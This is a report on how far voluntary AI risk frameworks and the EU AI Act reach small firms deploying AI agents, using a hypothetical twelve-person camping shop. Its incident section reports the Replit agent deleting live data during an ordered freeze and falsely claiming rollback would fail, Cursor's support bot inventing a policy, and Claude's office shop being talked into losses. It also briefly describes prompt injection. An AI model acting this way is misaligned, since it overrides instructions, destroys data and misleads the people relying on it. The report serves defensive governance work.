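# Small firms that deploy AI agents, and how far voluntary risk frameworks reach them

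## Small firms, AI agents and the frameworks meant to guide them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions with tools as well as producing text. A chatbot that explains a shop's returns policy only produces text. If the same model can also use the order database to find a purchase and the payment system to refund it, it is an agent. In *The Integrator Advantage*, a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) describe how an agent interprets a goal, breaks it into steps, looks up what it needs, calls tools, monitors the intermediate results, and then returns or carries out a result within defined boundaries.

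The developer, or lab, is the company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains the underlying model. A platform sells ready-made agents, usually built on a developer's model and often included in business software such as a help desk or an accounting package. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent to handle its own customers, stock or invoices. In principle the deployer decides which systems the agent may touch, how much money it may move, and who reviews its actions afterwards.

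Most deployers are small, because most businesses are. Under the EU's definition a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), or small firm for short, has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A micro-firm has fewer than 10 staff. By the estimate in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025), companies just above the line, with 250 to 499 staff, make up about 0.12% of the EU's roughly 26 million enterprises. (Statisticians use "small" more narrowly, for firms with 10 to 49 staff.)

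A voluntary framework is a published set of risk-management practices that no law obliges a firm to follow. The US standards agency NIST publishes one for AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC sell another, ISO/IEC 42001. Roughly, an organisation that follows either one works out which AI systems it has, judges what could go wrong with each and makes somebody responsible.

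In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich (2026) reviewed the research on smaller firms. They describe firms where an owner-manager makes most of the decisions, with few formal processes, short planning horizons and heavy dependence on outside vendors. They object that most "maturity models", scales that rate how advanced a company's use of AI is, presuppose specialist staff and dedicated oversight bodies. The same objection applies to a good deal of risk guidance, including some written with small companies in mind. For example, the "minimal" governance set that Koch and Wellbrock propose has fourteen items, including an agent register, a business owner, a technical owner, a risk classification, an incident process and a kill switch.

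### A shop with twelve staff

A hypothetical online shop sells camping equipment and employs twelve people: the owner, a buyer, a bookkeeper, someone who handles marketing and the website, two customer service staff and six warehouse workers. Nobody has safety or legal duties. Before the summer rush, the owner switched on the agent included in the shop's help-desk software. The agent reads incoming messages, looks up orders and writes the answers. It can issue refunds through the card processor, and it edits the stock records when a customer returns a tent.

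Koch and Wellbrock rank agents on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy with minimal human intervention). At level 3, the agent uses tools but a person approves each action. At level 4, it handles standard cases alone and passes unusual ones to a person. They recommend level 4 only once a firm has stable measurements and governance in place. The shop's agent runs at level 4, but the shop has neither. The owner never picked a level and left the software on its default setting.

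### Why the GDPR is the test case

Evidence on how small firms respond to AI frameworks is thin, but there is a great deal on how they responded to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's binding law on personal data. It has applied since 25 May 2018, so researchers have had more than eight years to study its effects. It covers almost any organisation that handles data about people in the EU, and a list of customers' addresses is enough to bring a firm under it. The camping shop must have a lawful reason for each use of personal data and tell customers what it does with their data. It normally has a month to respond when a customer asks for a copy of their data or for its deletion. It must keep the data secure, sign a contract with every supplier that processes the data on its behalf, and report a serious breach within 72 hours to the national data protection authority, which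 enforces the law. Article 30 requires a register of all these uses, called the record of processing. For the law's first seven years, firms with fewer than 250 staff could leave out only occasional, low-risk processing, so a firm with a payroll and regular customers still had to keep a register. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Complying with the GDPR also resembles following an AI framework. In both cases, a firm lists what it does, judges the risks, records the results and prepares for things to go wrong. Where small firms stalled under a law backed by fines, anyone who expects a framework without fines to get further needs to explain why. One possible reason is that a framework can be shorter than a regulation. Another is that an agent that refunds the wrong people costs the owner money the same week, whereas a sloppy privacy notice may cost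 nothing for years.

### How many small firms use AI, and how many use agents

In official surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of firms using AI, among the smallest firms each survey covers, ranges from one in seven to a little over one in four. The figures vary mostly because of differences in which firms are counted and what they are asked.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20.0% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025. The share was 7.7% in 2021 and 8.1% in 2023, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, so nearly all of the growth came after 2023. National figures run from 42.0% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Eurostat excludes firms with fewer than ten staff, which make up most of the businesses in Europe. The camping shop, with twelve, is just large enough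 to be counted. The Commission's annual report on SMEs puts AI use at 17.0% of small enterprises, 30.4% of medium ones and 55.0% of large ones, according to The Brussels Times' *EU SMEs climb in 2025, but AI adoption exposes a stark divide* (2026).

AI use among small firms rose from 7.1% in 2023 to 17.4% in 2025, according to official statistics cited in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, a paper for the OECD by Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026). Use rose more among large firms, widening the gap between the two from 23.4 to 34.6 percentage points.

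Since November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau's fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey has asked whether a firm uses AI "in any business function". It previously asked only about use in producing goods or services, so older figures are not comparable. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts overall use between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. Use rose among firms with 20 or more employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. About 14% of retail firms used AI. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* follows the same survey to August 2026, when the share using AI was still roughly a fifth among the smallest firms, compared with more than a third among the largest.

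The Census Bureau sampled about 1.2 million businesses for its more detailed AI supplement, and some 117,000 answered, a response rate of around 10% (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). That is a lot of answers, but the 90% of businesses that didn't respond may differ from those that did. Firms' own forecasts have been fairly accurate so far. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June was in line with this (Federal Reserve, 2026).

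In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports that 28% of firms with 0 to 9 staff were using AI in June 2026. A year earlier, *AI Adoption Research*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found about half that rate among firms with 5 to 9 staff. Part of the difference is a year of growth, and part is probably due to differences in the survey questions.

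| Survey | Period | Smallest firms covered | Largest firms | Figure for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, in The Brussels Times | 2025 | 17.0% (10–49 staff) | 55.0% | none |
| US, U.S. Census Bureau | Dec 2025 – May 2026 | under 20% (up to 4 staff) | 37% | none |
| UK, ONS | June 2026 | 28% (0–9 staff) | 49% | none |
| UK, DSIT | Feb – May 2025 | 14% (5–9 staff) | 36% | 7% of AI users |
| 12 OECD countries, Bianchini and colleagues | late 2025 – early 2026 | 61% of all respondents, not representative | not covered | 3.6% of AI users |

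Some estimates are much higher. ONS cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study in which around 78% of American firms and 71% of British firms report using AI. That study surveyed senior executives and counted any AI technology used anywhere in the company, and samples with more large firms give higher rates. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a twelve-person firm.

The last column of the table is the weakest because the big official series do not count agents separately. The ONS categories are types of technology, such as large language models or image processing, so an agent that issues refunds would be counted under large language models. The published American figures break down AI use by business function and by task. The EU figures break it down by type, such as text mining (about 12% of companies) or generating text, speech and code (9%).

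Only two of these surveys estimate how many firms use agents, and both estimates are low and uncertain. DSIT surveyed 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025. Sixteen per cent used AI, and 7% of those used "agentic AI", or a little over 1% of all the businesses. The sample included 59 agent users. In the follow-up interviews, few people knew the term and very few could define it, so some owners who had an agent may have answered no, and some who had a clever chatbot may have answered yes.

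Bianchini and colleagues received 2,018 responses, 1,376 of them from Japan, to a questionnaire that online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten passed to the firms that sell through them. They report that 3.6% of the 1,240 firms using AI deploy agents, which is about 45 firms, or 2% of all respondents. They also give 3.6% as the share of AI users that run customised or agentic tools across most of the business, which is a narrower group, so it is hard to tell which of the two the figure measures. The firms that deploy agents mainly use them to automate jobs with several steps, such as bookings, invoices and marketing campaigns.

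Fieldwork for both surveys ended well before December 2026, and the share is very likely higher by now. It would still have to rise a lot for the camping shop to be typical of shops its size, so the shop represents only the small firms that have already deployed AI agents.

### How an agent gets into a small firm

The agent usually comes in software that the firm already pays for or buys off the shelf. Of the agent users DSIT found, 65% had bought external software or a ready-to-use system. One micro-firm in retail and distribution told the interviewers, "We're just not technically smart enough to try and create our own." Getting agents through existing software should become more common, since 59% of the firms asked about their investment plans for the next year intended to embed AI in tools or systems they already had. In these cases, the software provider has made most of the safety decisions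 before the firm starts using the agent. For example, a setting controls whether the agent can refund €20 or €2,000 without asking, and the owner of the camping shop may not know it exists.

Some firms hire an integrator, which is a consultant or IT company that connects a model to the firm's systems. Among DSIT's agent users, 10% had outsourced the development. Koch and Wellbrock think the integrator's role matters more than the choice of model, and they describe three patterns an integrator can build. A read-first agent searches and drafts but cannot change any record. A prepare-and-approve agent fills in the refund or the booking and waits for a person to confirm it. A standard-case agent completes narrowly defined cases alone and passes anything else to a person. The pattern the shop gets would depend on what the owner asks for and what the integrator thinks to suggest. After the integrator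 moves on to the next client, models, prices and the shop's policies keep changing. Koch and Wellbrock would prefer that the firm develop the skill in its own staff, which is sound advice but difficult for a shop of twelve people.

In the last route, an employee builds an agent alone, using a subscription or a free account, and connects it to the company's email or order system. DSIT's 12% for in-house development may include a few of these agents, but the survey was bound to miss most of them because interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for technology. DSIT warns that this method gives no insight into "shadow" use.

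Surveys of workers suggest that surveys of firms may miss some AI use. In the ONS figures, 55% of employees and self-employed people use AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with ten or more staff report using it. These figures measure different things, so the gap only hints at undercounting. The American data are more comparable. Bonney and colleagues find that 18% of firms use AI in a business function and 23% have workers who use it in their tasks, sometimes without formal adoption by the firm. These figures all cover AI in general, and connecting an agent to a stock database is surely much rarer than asking a chatbot to polish an email.

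An agent that an employee builds usually works through that employee's login. If a marketing employee's agent changes 300 stock records overnight, the log records the changes under the employee's name. Koch and Wellbrock argue that an agent should have its own identity, with only the permissions its job needs and credentials that the firm can revoke. They cite a Cloud Security Alliance finding that 68% of surveyed organisations cannot clearly tell human activity from that of AI agents. Small firms are far from managing access this way. Only 13% of the firms that Bianchini and colleagues surveyed regularly review which staff have access to which systems, and 46% have minimal digital security measures or none.

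Bank records do not fill the gap either. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* reports that 1.6% of firms starting in 2023 paid for an AI tool in their first month of activity, compared with 6.5% of those starting in 2025. But payment data omit free accounts, and they record an agent bundled into help-desk software only as a payment for that software.

### When an agent goes wrong

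The best-known case involving a small company dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for people who build software companies. Lemkin was building an application with the agent on Replit, a platform where users create software by describing what they want, and was posting publicly about the process. The agent could run commands directly on the application's live database. Although Lemkin had told it to freeze all changes, it deleted live records on roughly 1,200 executives and about as many companies, then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one, and it restored the data.

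Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That separation would have prevented the deletion, because a command fails if the agent has no permission to run it. Lemkin's instruction was only part of the text the model processed, so it could not block the command. Replit, unlike an individual customer, could also put the separation in place for every customer at once.

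The other case is closer to the camping shop. In April 2025 some users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that the program logged them out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and got a reply signed "Sam", saying that a subscription covered only one device as a security policy. "Sam" was an AI system that answered support email, and it had made the policy up. The exchange spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some customers said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, apologised and said it would label AI replies to support email.

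Anysphere was hardly a typical small business, with few staff but annualised revenue already above $100 million. But any small firm could have the same set-up. As far as public reports show, the system could only send email in the company's name, and that was enough to cause the problem. A rule that passes policy questions to a person, unless an approved text contains the answer, would have stopped the reply before it went out. The label would not have stopped it, but it would have given the customer reason to doubt what "Sam" wrote.

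Neither agent moved money. The closest recorded case of an agent doing so is a trial in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let the model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic published the results that June. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message. Staff talked it into giving out discount codes, it sold some goods below cost, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop lost money over the month. The customers were AI company employees, some of whom were trying to make the agent fail, and the model is long out of date. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models, held to stricter procedures, had largely stopped the losses. A price floor enforced in the till software, and payment details that the model could not alter, would have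 prevented much of the trouble.

These three cases don't show how common such incidents are. They became known because a founder with a large audience, a crowd of programmers and an AI developer each chose to publish them. When a help-desk agent refunds the same €80 tent twice to a customer who writes persuasive emails, the bookkeeper may notice a month or two later, but no statistics office hears of it.

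### From framework to practice

The camping shop has to get through roughly six steps before a published framework changes what its agent can do.

1. Hearing of it. Somebody at the shop has to learn that the framework exists. This is a real hurdle even when there is money on offer: among firms that had not used public support for digitalisation, 65% told Bianchini and colleagues that they had not known about it.
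2. Understanding it. The owner has to work out which parts concern a help-desk agent and what they mean in a shop. According to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*, 26% of small and medium-sized firms in an OECD survey said they could not understand the digital regulations they were supposed to comply with.
3. Finding the time and money. The hours come out of somebody's other work. In the survey by Bianchini and colleagues, 38% of firms named lack of time for training as an obstacle to using digital tools, and 39% named maintenance costs.
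4. Writing the documents. The shop draws up a list of its agents, a risk assessment and a page on who is responsible. It may write them itself or fill in a template, a ready-made document.
5. Changing the practice. Somebody lowers the refund limit, takes away the agent's right to overwrite stock records, or reads through its refunds every Friday.
6. Being checked. Somebody outside the shop, perhaps an auditor, an insurer, a large customer or a public authority, looks at whether the practice matches the documents. Only 7% of the firms that Bianchini and colleagues surveyed have an outside expert assess their cybersecurity at least once a year.

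The percentages come from questions about digital tools and security, and from firms that already sell online, so they are probably more favourable than those for the average small firm would be. They cannot be multiplied together, since each has its own base. But if p₁ is the share of small deployers that hear of a framework, p₂ the share of those that understand it, and so on, the share that changes its practice is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. If 80% of firms got through each step, which would be a remarkable success, about 33% would change their practice. At 50% a step, about 3% would. The sixth step does not add firms directly, but a firm that expects a check has a reason to take the other five seriously.

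Firms do not always follow these steps in order. An owner who reads about the SaaStr case may cut an agent's permissions the same day without documenting the change. The opposite also happens. In checkbox compliance, a firm produces the documents a rule requires without changing its practices. Because step four looks like progress from outside, the number of firms with an AI policy is a poor guide to what their agents can do.

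Reach, which is what ultimately matters, is the share of small deployers that run their agents more safely because of a framework. This definition excludes some firms that a survey would count. If the bookkeeper would have capped refunds at €50 anyway, the shop does not count towards reach, even though a framework recommends a cap. The definition also includes firms that took no steps themselves. If the company that makes the help-desk software ships its agent with the €50 cap already on because it follows a framework, the camping shop counts, even if the owner never hears of the framework.

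## What AI risk frameworks ask a deployer to do

NIST and ISO wrote the two best-known AI frameworks for organisations of any size using any kind of AI. Both date from 2023, before many firms ran agents. They describe how a well-run organisation handles AI in general, so a deployer has to work out alone what that means for, say, a camping shop's help-desk agent that issues refunds. Singapore has since published a framework about agents, and several public bodies and researchers have written short guides for small firms. The EU also has a binding law, but most of its duties don't apply to the camping shop.

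### The NIST framework

NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for free, voluntary use, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It has four functions. "Govern" means setting policies for AI and deciding who is responsible for it. "Map" means working out what each system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing for those risks and tracking them, and "Manage" means deciding what to do about them.

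The four functions contain 19 categories, which are divided into 72 subcategories: 19 for govern, 18 for map, 22 for measure and 13 for manage. Each subcategory describes, in a sentence or so, a result the organisation should reach. Some suit the camping shop well, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems and having a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Others make little sense there, such as documenting the environmental impact of training a model. If the owner spent an hour on each subcategory, the reading and note-taking would take nine working days. NIST does not expect that and warns against treating the framework as a checklist, but someone then has to choose which subcategories to apply.

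In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, a version of the framework fitted to that technology. It lists 12 risks and roughly 200 suggested actions. One of the risks is "confabulation", NIST's word for confident false output, such as the one-device policy that Cursor's support system invented. The profile mostly concerns what a model generates rather than what an agent does. An agent could write a correct email and still refund the wrong order.

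NIST is now revising the main framework. According to the page for NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction does not concern agents or small firms.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for a management system. A management system is a set of policies, roles and routines that an organisation runs continuously and improves, as a factory does for quality under ISO 9001. A firm that follows the standard writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and impacts of its AI systems, audits itself and has its management review the results.

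Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls in nine groups, which include data, the system's life cycle, and relations with suppliers and customers. The firm must consider every control and write a "statement of applicability" that says which ones it uses and justifies leaving out the rest. A firm that trains no models can exclude many of them, but it still has to write the justifications and arrange an internal audit by someone impartial. In a twelve-person firm where the owner switched on the agent and the marketing employee connected it, the auditor would have to be someone else, such as the bookkeeper or an outsider.

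Unlike the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a certificate, which an independent body issues for three years, with yearly check-ups. Certifiers quote prices case by case, so the figures here are estimates. Under the audit rules for ISO/IEC 27001, the sister standard on information security, a first audit of a firm with 11 to 15 staff takes about six auditor days. If an AI audit takes as long and an auditor costs €1,000 to €1,500 a day, the first audit costs €6,000 to €9,000. Two yearly check-ups, each a third as long, bring the three-year total to between €10,000 and €15,000. The firm also pays for the standard itself and any consultant, and the cost of its own staff time could easily exceed the auditor's bill. A software company whose large customers demand the certificate may find this worth the money, but a tent shop's customers won't ask for one.

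### Singapore's framework for agents

The framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) starts instead from what an agent can do and who can stop it. The government launched it in Davos in January 2026. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises deploying agents. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA issued version 1.5 in May and updated it in June. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers firms that buy agents as well as firms that build them, so it applies to the camping shop.

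IMDA's framework has four parts: limit the risks in advance, make particular people accountable, put technical controls in place, and equip the people who use the agent. More usefully, it separates an agent's action-space (the systems it can reach and what it may do there) from its autonomy (how far it decides the steps for itself). An agent that can only read the order database can't damage a record, however freely it plans. The shop's agent has a wide action-space (orders, payments, stock records, outgoing email) and a lot of autonomy. Narrowing the action-space is usually easier than reducing autonomy, because it is a matter of permissions.

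IMDA then lists factors that make an agent riskier, several of which apply to the shop's agent. It can change records as well as read them, it handles personal data, and it reads messages from strangers. Those messages expose it to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the agent in text that it will process. IMDA's example of a hard-to-reverse action is sending an email to an outside party.

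Another factor is whether an outside company supplies the agent, since the deployer then sees less of how it works. This partly conflicts with other advice for small firms, which is to buy a service so that the supplier does the work of running the model. For a firm of twelve people, buying seems right even though it reduces visibility, because nobody there could maintain a home-made agent.

For agents, IMDA recommends enforcing approvals in the system itself where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. Replit's agent did roughly this when it deleted Jason Lemkin's records during a freeze. IMDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to approve whatever the machine proposes, and suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how fast they respond. If the customer service staff approve two hundred refunds in a row at two seconds each,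 the approval step provides no protection.

The framework's most practical page for a small firm is a case study of Dayos, a Singapore company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a sample is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sells agent software, so it had the skills to do this and a reason to show that it works, but the scoring needs no technical knowledge. The camping shop could let its agent answer "Where is my parcel?" alone, and might also let it refund a tent that the warehouse has already scanned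 back in. A refund for a tent that the warehouse has not received would wait for a person.

NIST has made less progress on agents. In early 2026 it asked for comments on securing them, and the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies. The most common requests included a version of NIST's guidance specific to agents and an enforcement layer that applies fixed rules outside the model. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that the federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm, because nobody has broken in.

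In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft report that classifies attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December. (The draft calls agents "Agentic SI Systems" because NIST has begun to write SI, for "super intelligence", in place of AI.) The report is meant to give other standards and practice guides a common vocabulary, so it would help a shop only later, through a guide or product built on it.

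### What the framework would mean for the camping shop

Singapore's framework fits the shop best, so the table below presents it as a task list. The hours are this report's own estimates, based on one agent inside bought software, about ten refunds a day that each take a person one minute to approve, 250 working days a year, and half an hour a week spent reading logs.

| Task | Who does it | First time (hours) | Each year after (hours) |
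|---|---|---|---|
| Read the framework and pick out what applies | Owner | 4 | 1 |
| List every agent, including any that staff built, and what each can read, change or send | Marketing employee, owner | 3 | 4 |
| Sort the agent's actions by severity, reversibility and ease of review | Owner, bookkeeper, one customer service employee | 5 | 2 |
| Set the limits in the software: refund cap, no overwriting of stock records, a separate login | Marketing employee, with the supplier's support line | 5 | 2 |
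| Name the person responsible and read the supplier's contract | Owner | 4 | 1 |
| Set up approvals, then approve refunds above the cap | Owner, customer service | 2 | 42 |
| Test with invented messages, including attempts to get a forbidden refund | Customer service, marketing employee | 6 | 6 |
| Switch on logs, then read a sample every week | Bookkeeper | 2 | 26 |
| Write down how to stop the agent and reverse its mistakes | Owner | 2 | 1 |
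| Brief the five people who work with the agent | Owner prepares, all five attend | 7 | 5 |
| Tell customers that an AI system is answering | Marketing employee | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **41** | **90** |

At €35 an hour, roughly the average labour cost in the EU, the 41 hours of set-up would cost about €1,400, and upkeep would cost about €3,150 a year. The set-up cost could fall by half if the help-desk software has clear settings for all this, or double if the shop needs an integrator to change them. The owner would have to do about 17 of the 41 hours, or two full days of work, before the summer rush.

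Approvals and log reading make up three quarters of the yearly hours. They are also the tasks a busy firm drops first, and nobody outside the firm would notice. Some of the approval time would replace work the staff did before the firm deployed the agent, so not all of it is added by the framework.

The hours are also a poor guide to how much each task matters. The limits take five hours to set and keep working even if nobody in the shop thinks about the agent again. The list of agents and the named person may change nothing by themselves, but the list is how the owner would find out that the marketing employee has connected a private assistant to the stock database. IMDA has a case study on such an assistant, the open-source OpenClaw, and advises against installing it on a main work computer that holds sensitive data or giving it unrestricted access to files.

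### Short guides for small firms

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) acknowledges that most AI guidance, including its own, assumes an organisation with abundant resources. Its guide for smaller firms reduces the work to five first steps: check whether the firm is ready for AI, write rules for staff who use AI tools on their own, choose a suitable use, limit what the system can access and do, and decide which protections to put in place first. CSET considers it a good result if a firm decides at the first step to wait.

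CSET's guide does not require a chief AI officer, specialist team or review board, and it lets one existing manager hold several roles. It keeps trial runs, staged launches and the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access it strictly needs. These are good choices for a shop with an agent, but the guide is mainly about adopting AI tools and gives systems that act on their own only a sentence or two. It recommends using AI to support customer service staff and never giving it sole authority over a decision, whereas the camping shop's agent already decides refunds alone. It also recommends consulting "your organization's lawyers", which the shop does not have.

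New Zealand's business.govt.nz guidance is meant for firms without lawyers. It consists largely of checklists, such as eight privacy questions to ask before using a tool. Under its rule for new tasks, firms go ahead if the risk is low, and slow down and get a review if it is higher. If something goes wrong, staff should stop the activity, contain the problem, check what the tool shared or generated, fix the process and tell whoever needs to know. A short passage on agents lists five risks, including hidden instructions, changes that are hard to undo and poor logs, but doesn't explain what to do about them. An owner would learn that automated refunds can be hard to reverse, but not that a cap would help or where to look for one.

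In October 2025, Australia's National AI Centre replaced its ten voluntary guardrails with six practices: decide who is accountable, understand the impacts, manage the risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and keep human control. It publishes a basic edition of the guidance for organisations starting out and a longer one for technical and governance specialists, with templates for an AI policy and an AI register. The basic edition omits most of the technical detail, where guidance on an agent's settings would appear.

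In the United Kingdom, DSIT began consulting in November 2024 on AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment questionnaire designed with small firms in mind. DSIT distilled it from ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act. A firm answers questions such as whether it keeps a record of its AI systems and has a way to report problems. DSIT states in the draft that the tool assesses an organisation's processes and does not evaluate the AI products it uses. The camping shop could answer every question well while its agent still issued refunds without a limit.

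All four guides save the owner time by cutting documents, roles and technical instructions. A twelve-person firm loses little without the documents and roles, but it also loses the technical instructions, which are what would change how the agent runs.

### What EU law requires of a deployer

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law alongside these frameworks. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it, with effect from 27 July 2026. The Act uses "deployer" much as this report does, for an organisation "using an AI system under its authority", as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most of the Act's obligations fall on the provider, which develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its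 own name.

| Duty | Applies from | At the camping shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nine practices | February 2025; the ninth, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, December 2026 | Applies, with nothing to change |
| AI literacy of staff | February 2025, softened in July 2026 | Applies |
| Transparency | August 2026 | Falls mainly on the software supplier |
| High-risk duties for a list of sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 (was August 2026) | Only if the shop adds such a use |
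| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (was August 2027) | None |

Only the literacy duty applies to nearly every firm with an AI tool, and the amendment weakened it. Firms previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that the stricter version did not suit every kind of firm and burdened smaller ones most. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. For the camping shop, the one-hour briefing in the task list would probably be enough.

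It is less obvious who the transparency rules apply to, and FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, urges its members to check at once whether the rules cover their systems. The provider of an AI system that talks to customers must design it so that they know they are talking to AI. Deployers have narrower duties, such as labelling deepfakes. So the duty that would have applied to Cursor's "Sam" falls on the maker of the shop's help-desk software. But if the marketing employee builds a customer-facing agent that runs under the shop's name, the shop may count as the provider.

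The AI Act's heavier duties for deployers apply to high-risk systems. A deployer of one must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and affected people that it is in use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the high-risk uses, which include sorting CVs, credit scoring, grading exams, safety components in critical infrastructure, and biometric identification. The list is based on the harm a system could do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not include answering questions about parcels, refunding a tent or correcting a stock count. A wrong refund costs the shop money but does not affect anyone's fundamental rights.

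The shop could take on the Act's high-risk duties without noticing. If the owner lets an AI tool rank applicants for summer warehouse jobs, those duties will apply to the tool from December 2027. They would also apply to credit scoring for a pay-later offer. Software that flags angry emails is not affected, because the Act counts emotion recognition only where it relies on biometric data such as a voice. A call-monitoring tool that infers the mood of the shop's own staff from their voices is already banned.

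The relief for small firms goes mostly to those that build AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists simplified technical documentation, lighter expectations on quality management, priority access to regulatory sandboxes (where companies test systems under a regulator's supervision) and lower caps on fines. The amendment extends these measures to "small mid-caps", which Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover. ACT, a lobby group for small technology companies, welcomes several of the changes in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) but says gaps remain.

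A small deployer benefits mainly from a lower cap on fines. For most breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small firm. A small firm with a turnover of €3 million would face at most €90,000.

Legal scholars disagree on how much the amendment achieved. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only postponed the problem, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. That complaint matters to a company that sells recruitment software. The amendment changed little for the camping shop, because the Act already required little of it. When a voluntary framework recommends a refund cap, no legal duty therefore supports the recommendation unless other laws, such as the GDPR or consumer protection law, impose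 a similar requirement.

### Assessing the organisation or the agent

A firm can fully follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and still be unable to say what its agent may do. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) observe that such frameworks set objectives and controls for organisations but do not prescribe a single model for governing an agent while it runs. They propose a system that logs each step and calls in a person under set conditions. They illustrate it with a customer service email agent but do not test it in practice.

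Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) write in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that no published standard specifies how to state, in a testable form, what a deployed agent may do, how autonomously, in what setting and with what containment. An organisation's paperwork also goes out of date, because an agent's risk changes when its supplier updates the model, adds a tool or widens its access. A deployment can then exceed its limits without anyone having decided that it should.

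They propose assessing each deployment separately. For a deployment D, the scope of the assessment is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the level of autonomy, O the setting in which the agent works, A⁺ the actions it may take, A⁻ the actions it may not, and C the controls that contain it. The scope goes into a profile together with the evidence, the minimum performance required, an expiry rule and the issuer. For the camping shop, T would be the tier at which the agent handles a whole task and asks for help when unsure. O would be messages from customers with an order number. A⁺ might be looking up orders and refunding up to €50 for goods the warehouse has scanned in, and A⁻ changing prices or paying a refund to a different card. C would include the cap in the payment system, the log and the off switch.

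Each element can turn out to be false. The claim about C is false if the firm has documented a control that is missing from the running configuration. A tester could check this by asking the shop's agent for a refund of €51. Reading the shop's AI policy would not settle the question, which leaves room for checkbox compliance.

The proposal is a working draft for banks, which have risk departments, and a twelve-person firm is unlikely to compile evidence packages. Hsu and colleagues do suggest that a platform could carry a profile that sets a ceiling for every agent on it, which would move most of the work to the supplier. The proposal comes partly from MLCommons, an industry consortium that would help run the scheme, and one of the paper's co-authors works at Zendesk, which sells help-desk software. Assessing only the agents a firm knows about would also miss any that employees built in their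 own time, and the firm would need an organisation-wide inventory to find those.

Defenders of the general frameworks reply that NIST and ISO meant organisations to adapt them. NIST's profiles and ISO's statement of applicability exist for that purpose. Both sets of critics partly accept this, since they present their proposals as additions to the frameworks rather than replacements. The reply is convincing for a bank, which can pay people to turn "manage third-party risk" into a list of permissions. For the camping shop, adapting the framework is most of the work of using it. A general framework cannot specify whether the owner should set the cap at €50 or €200, which menu the cap is in, or whether the software has one.

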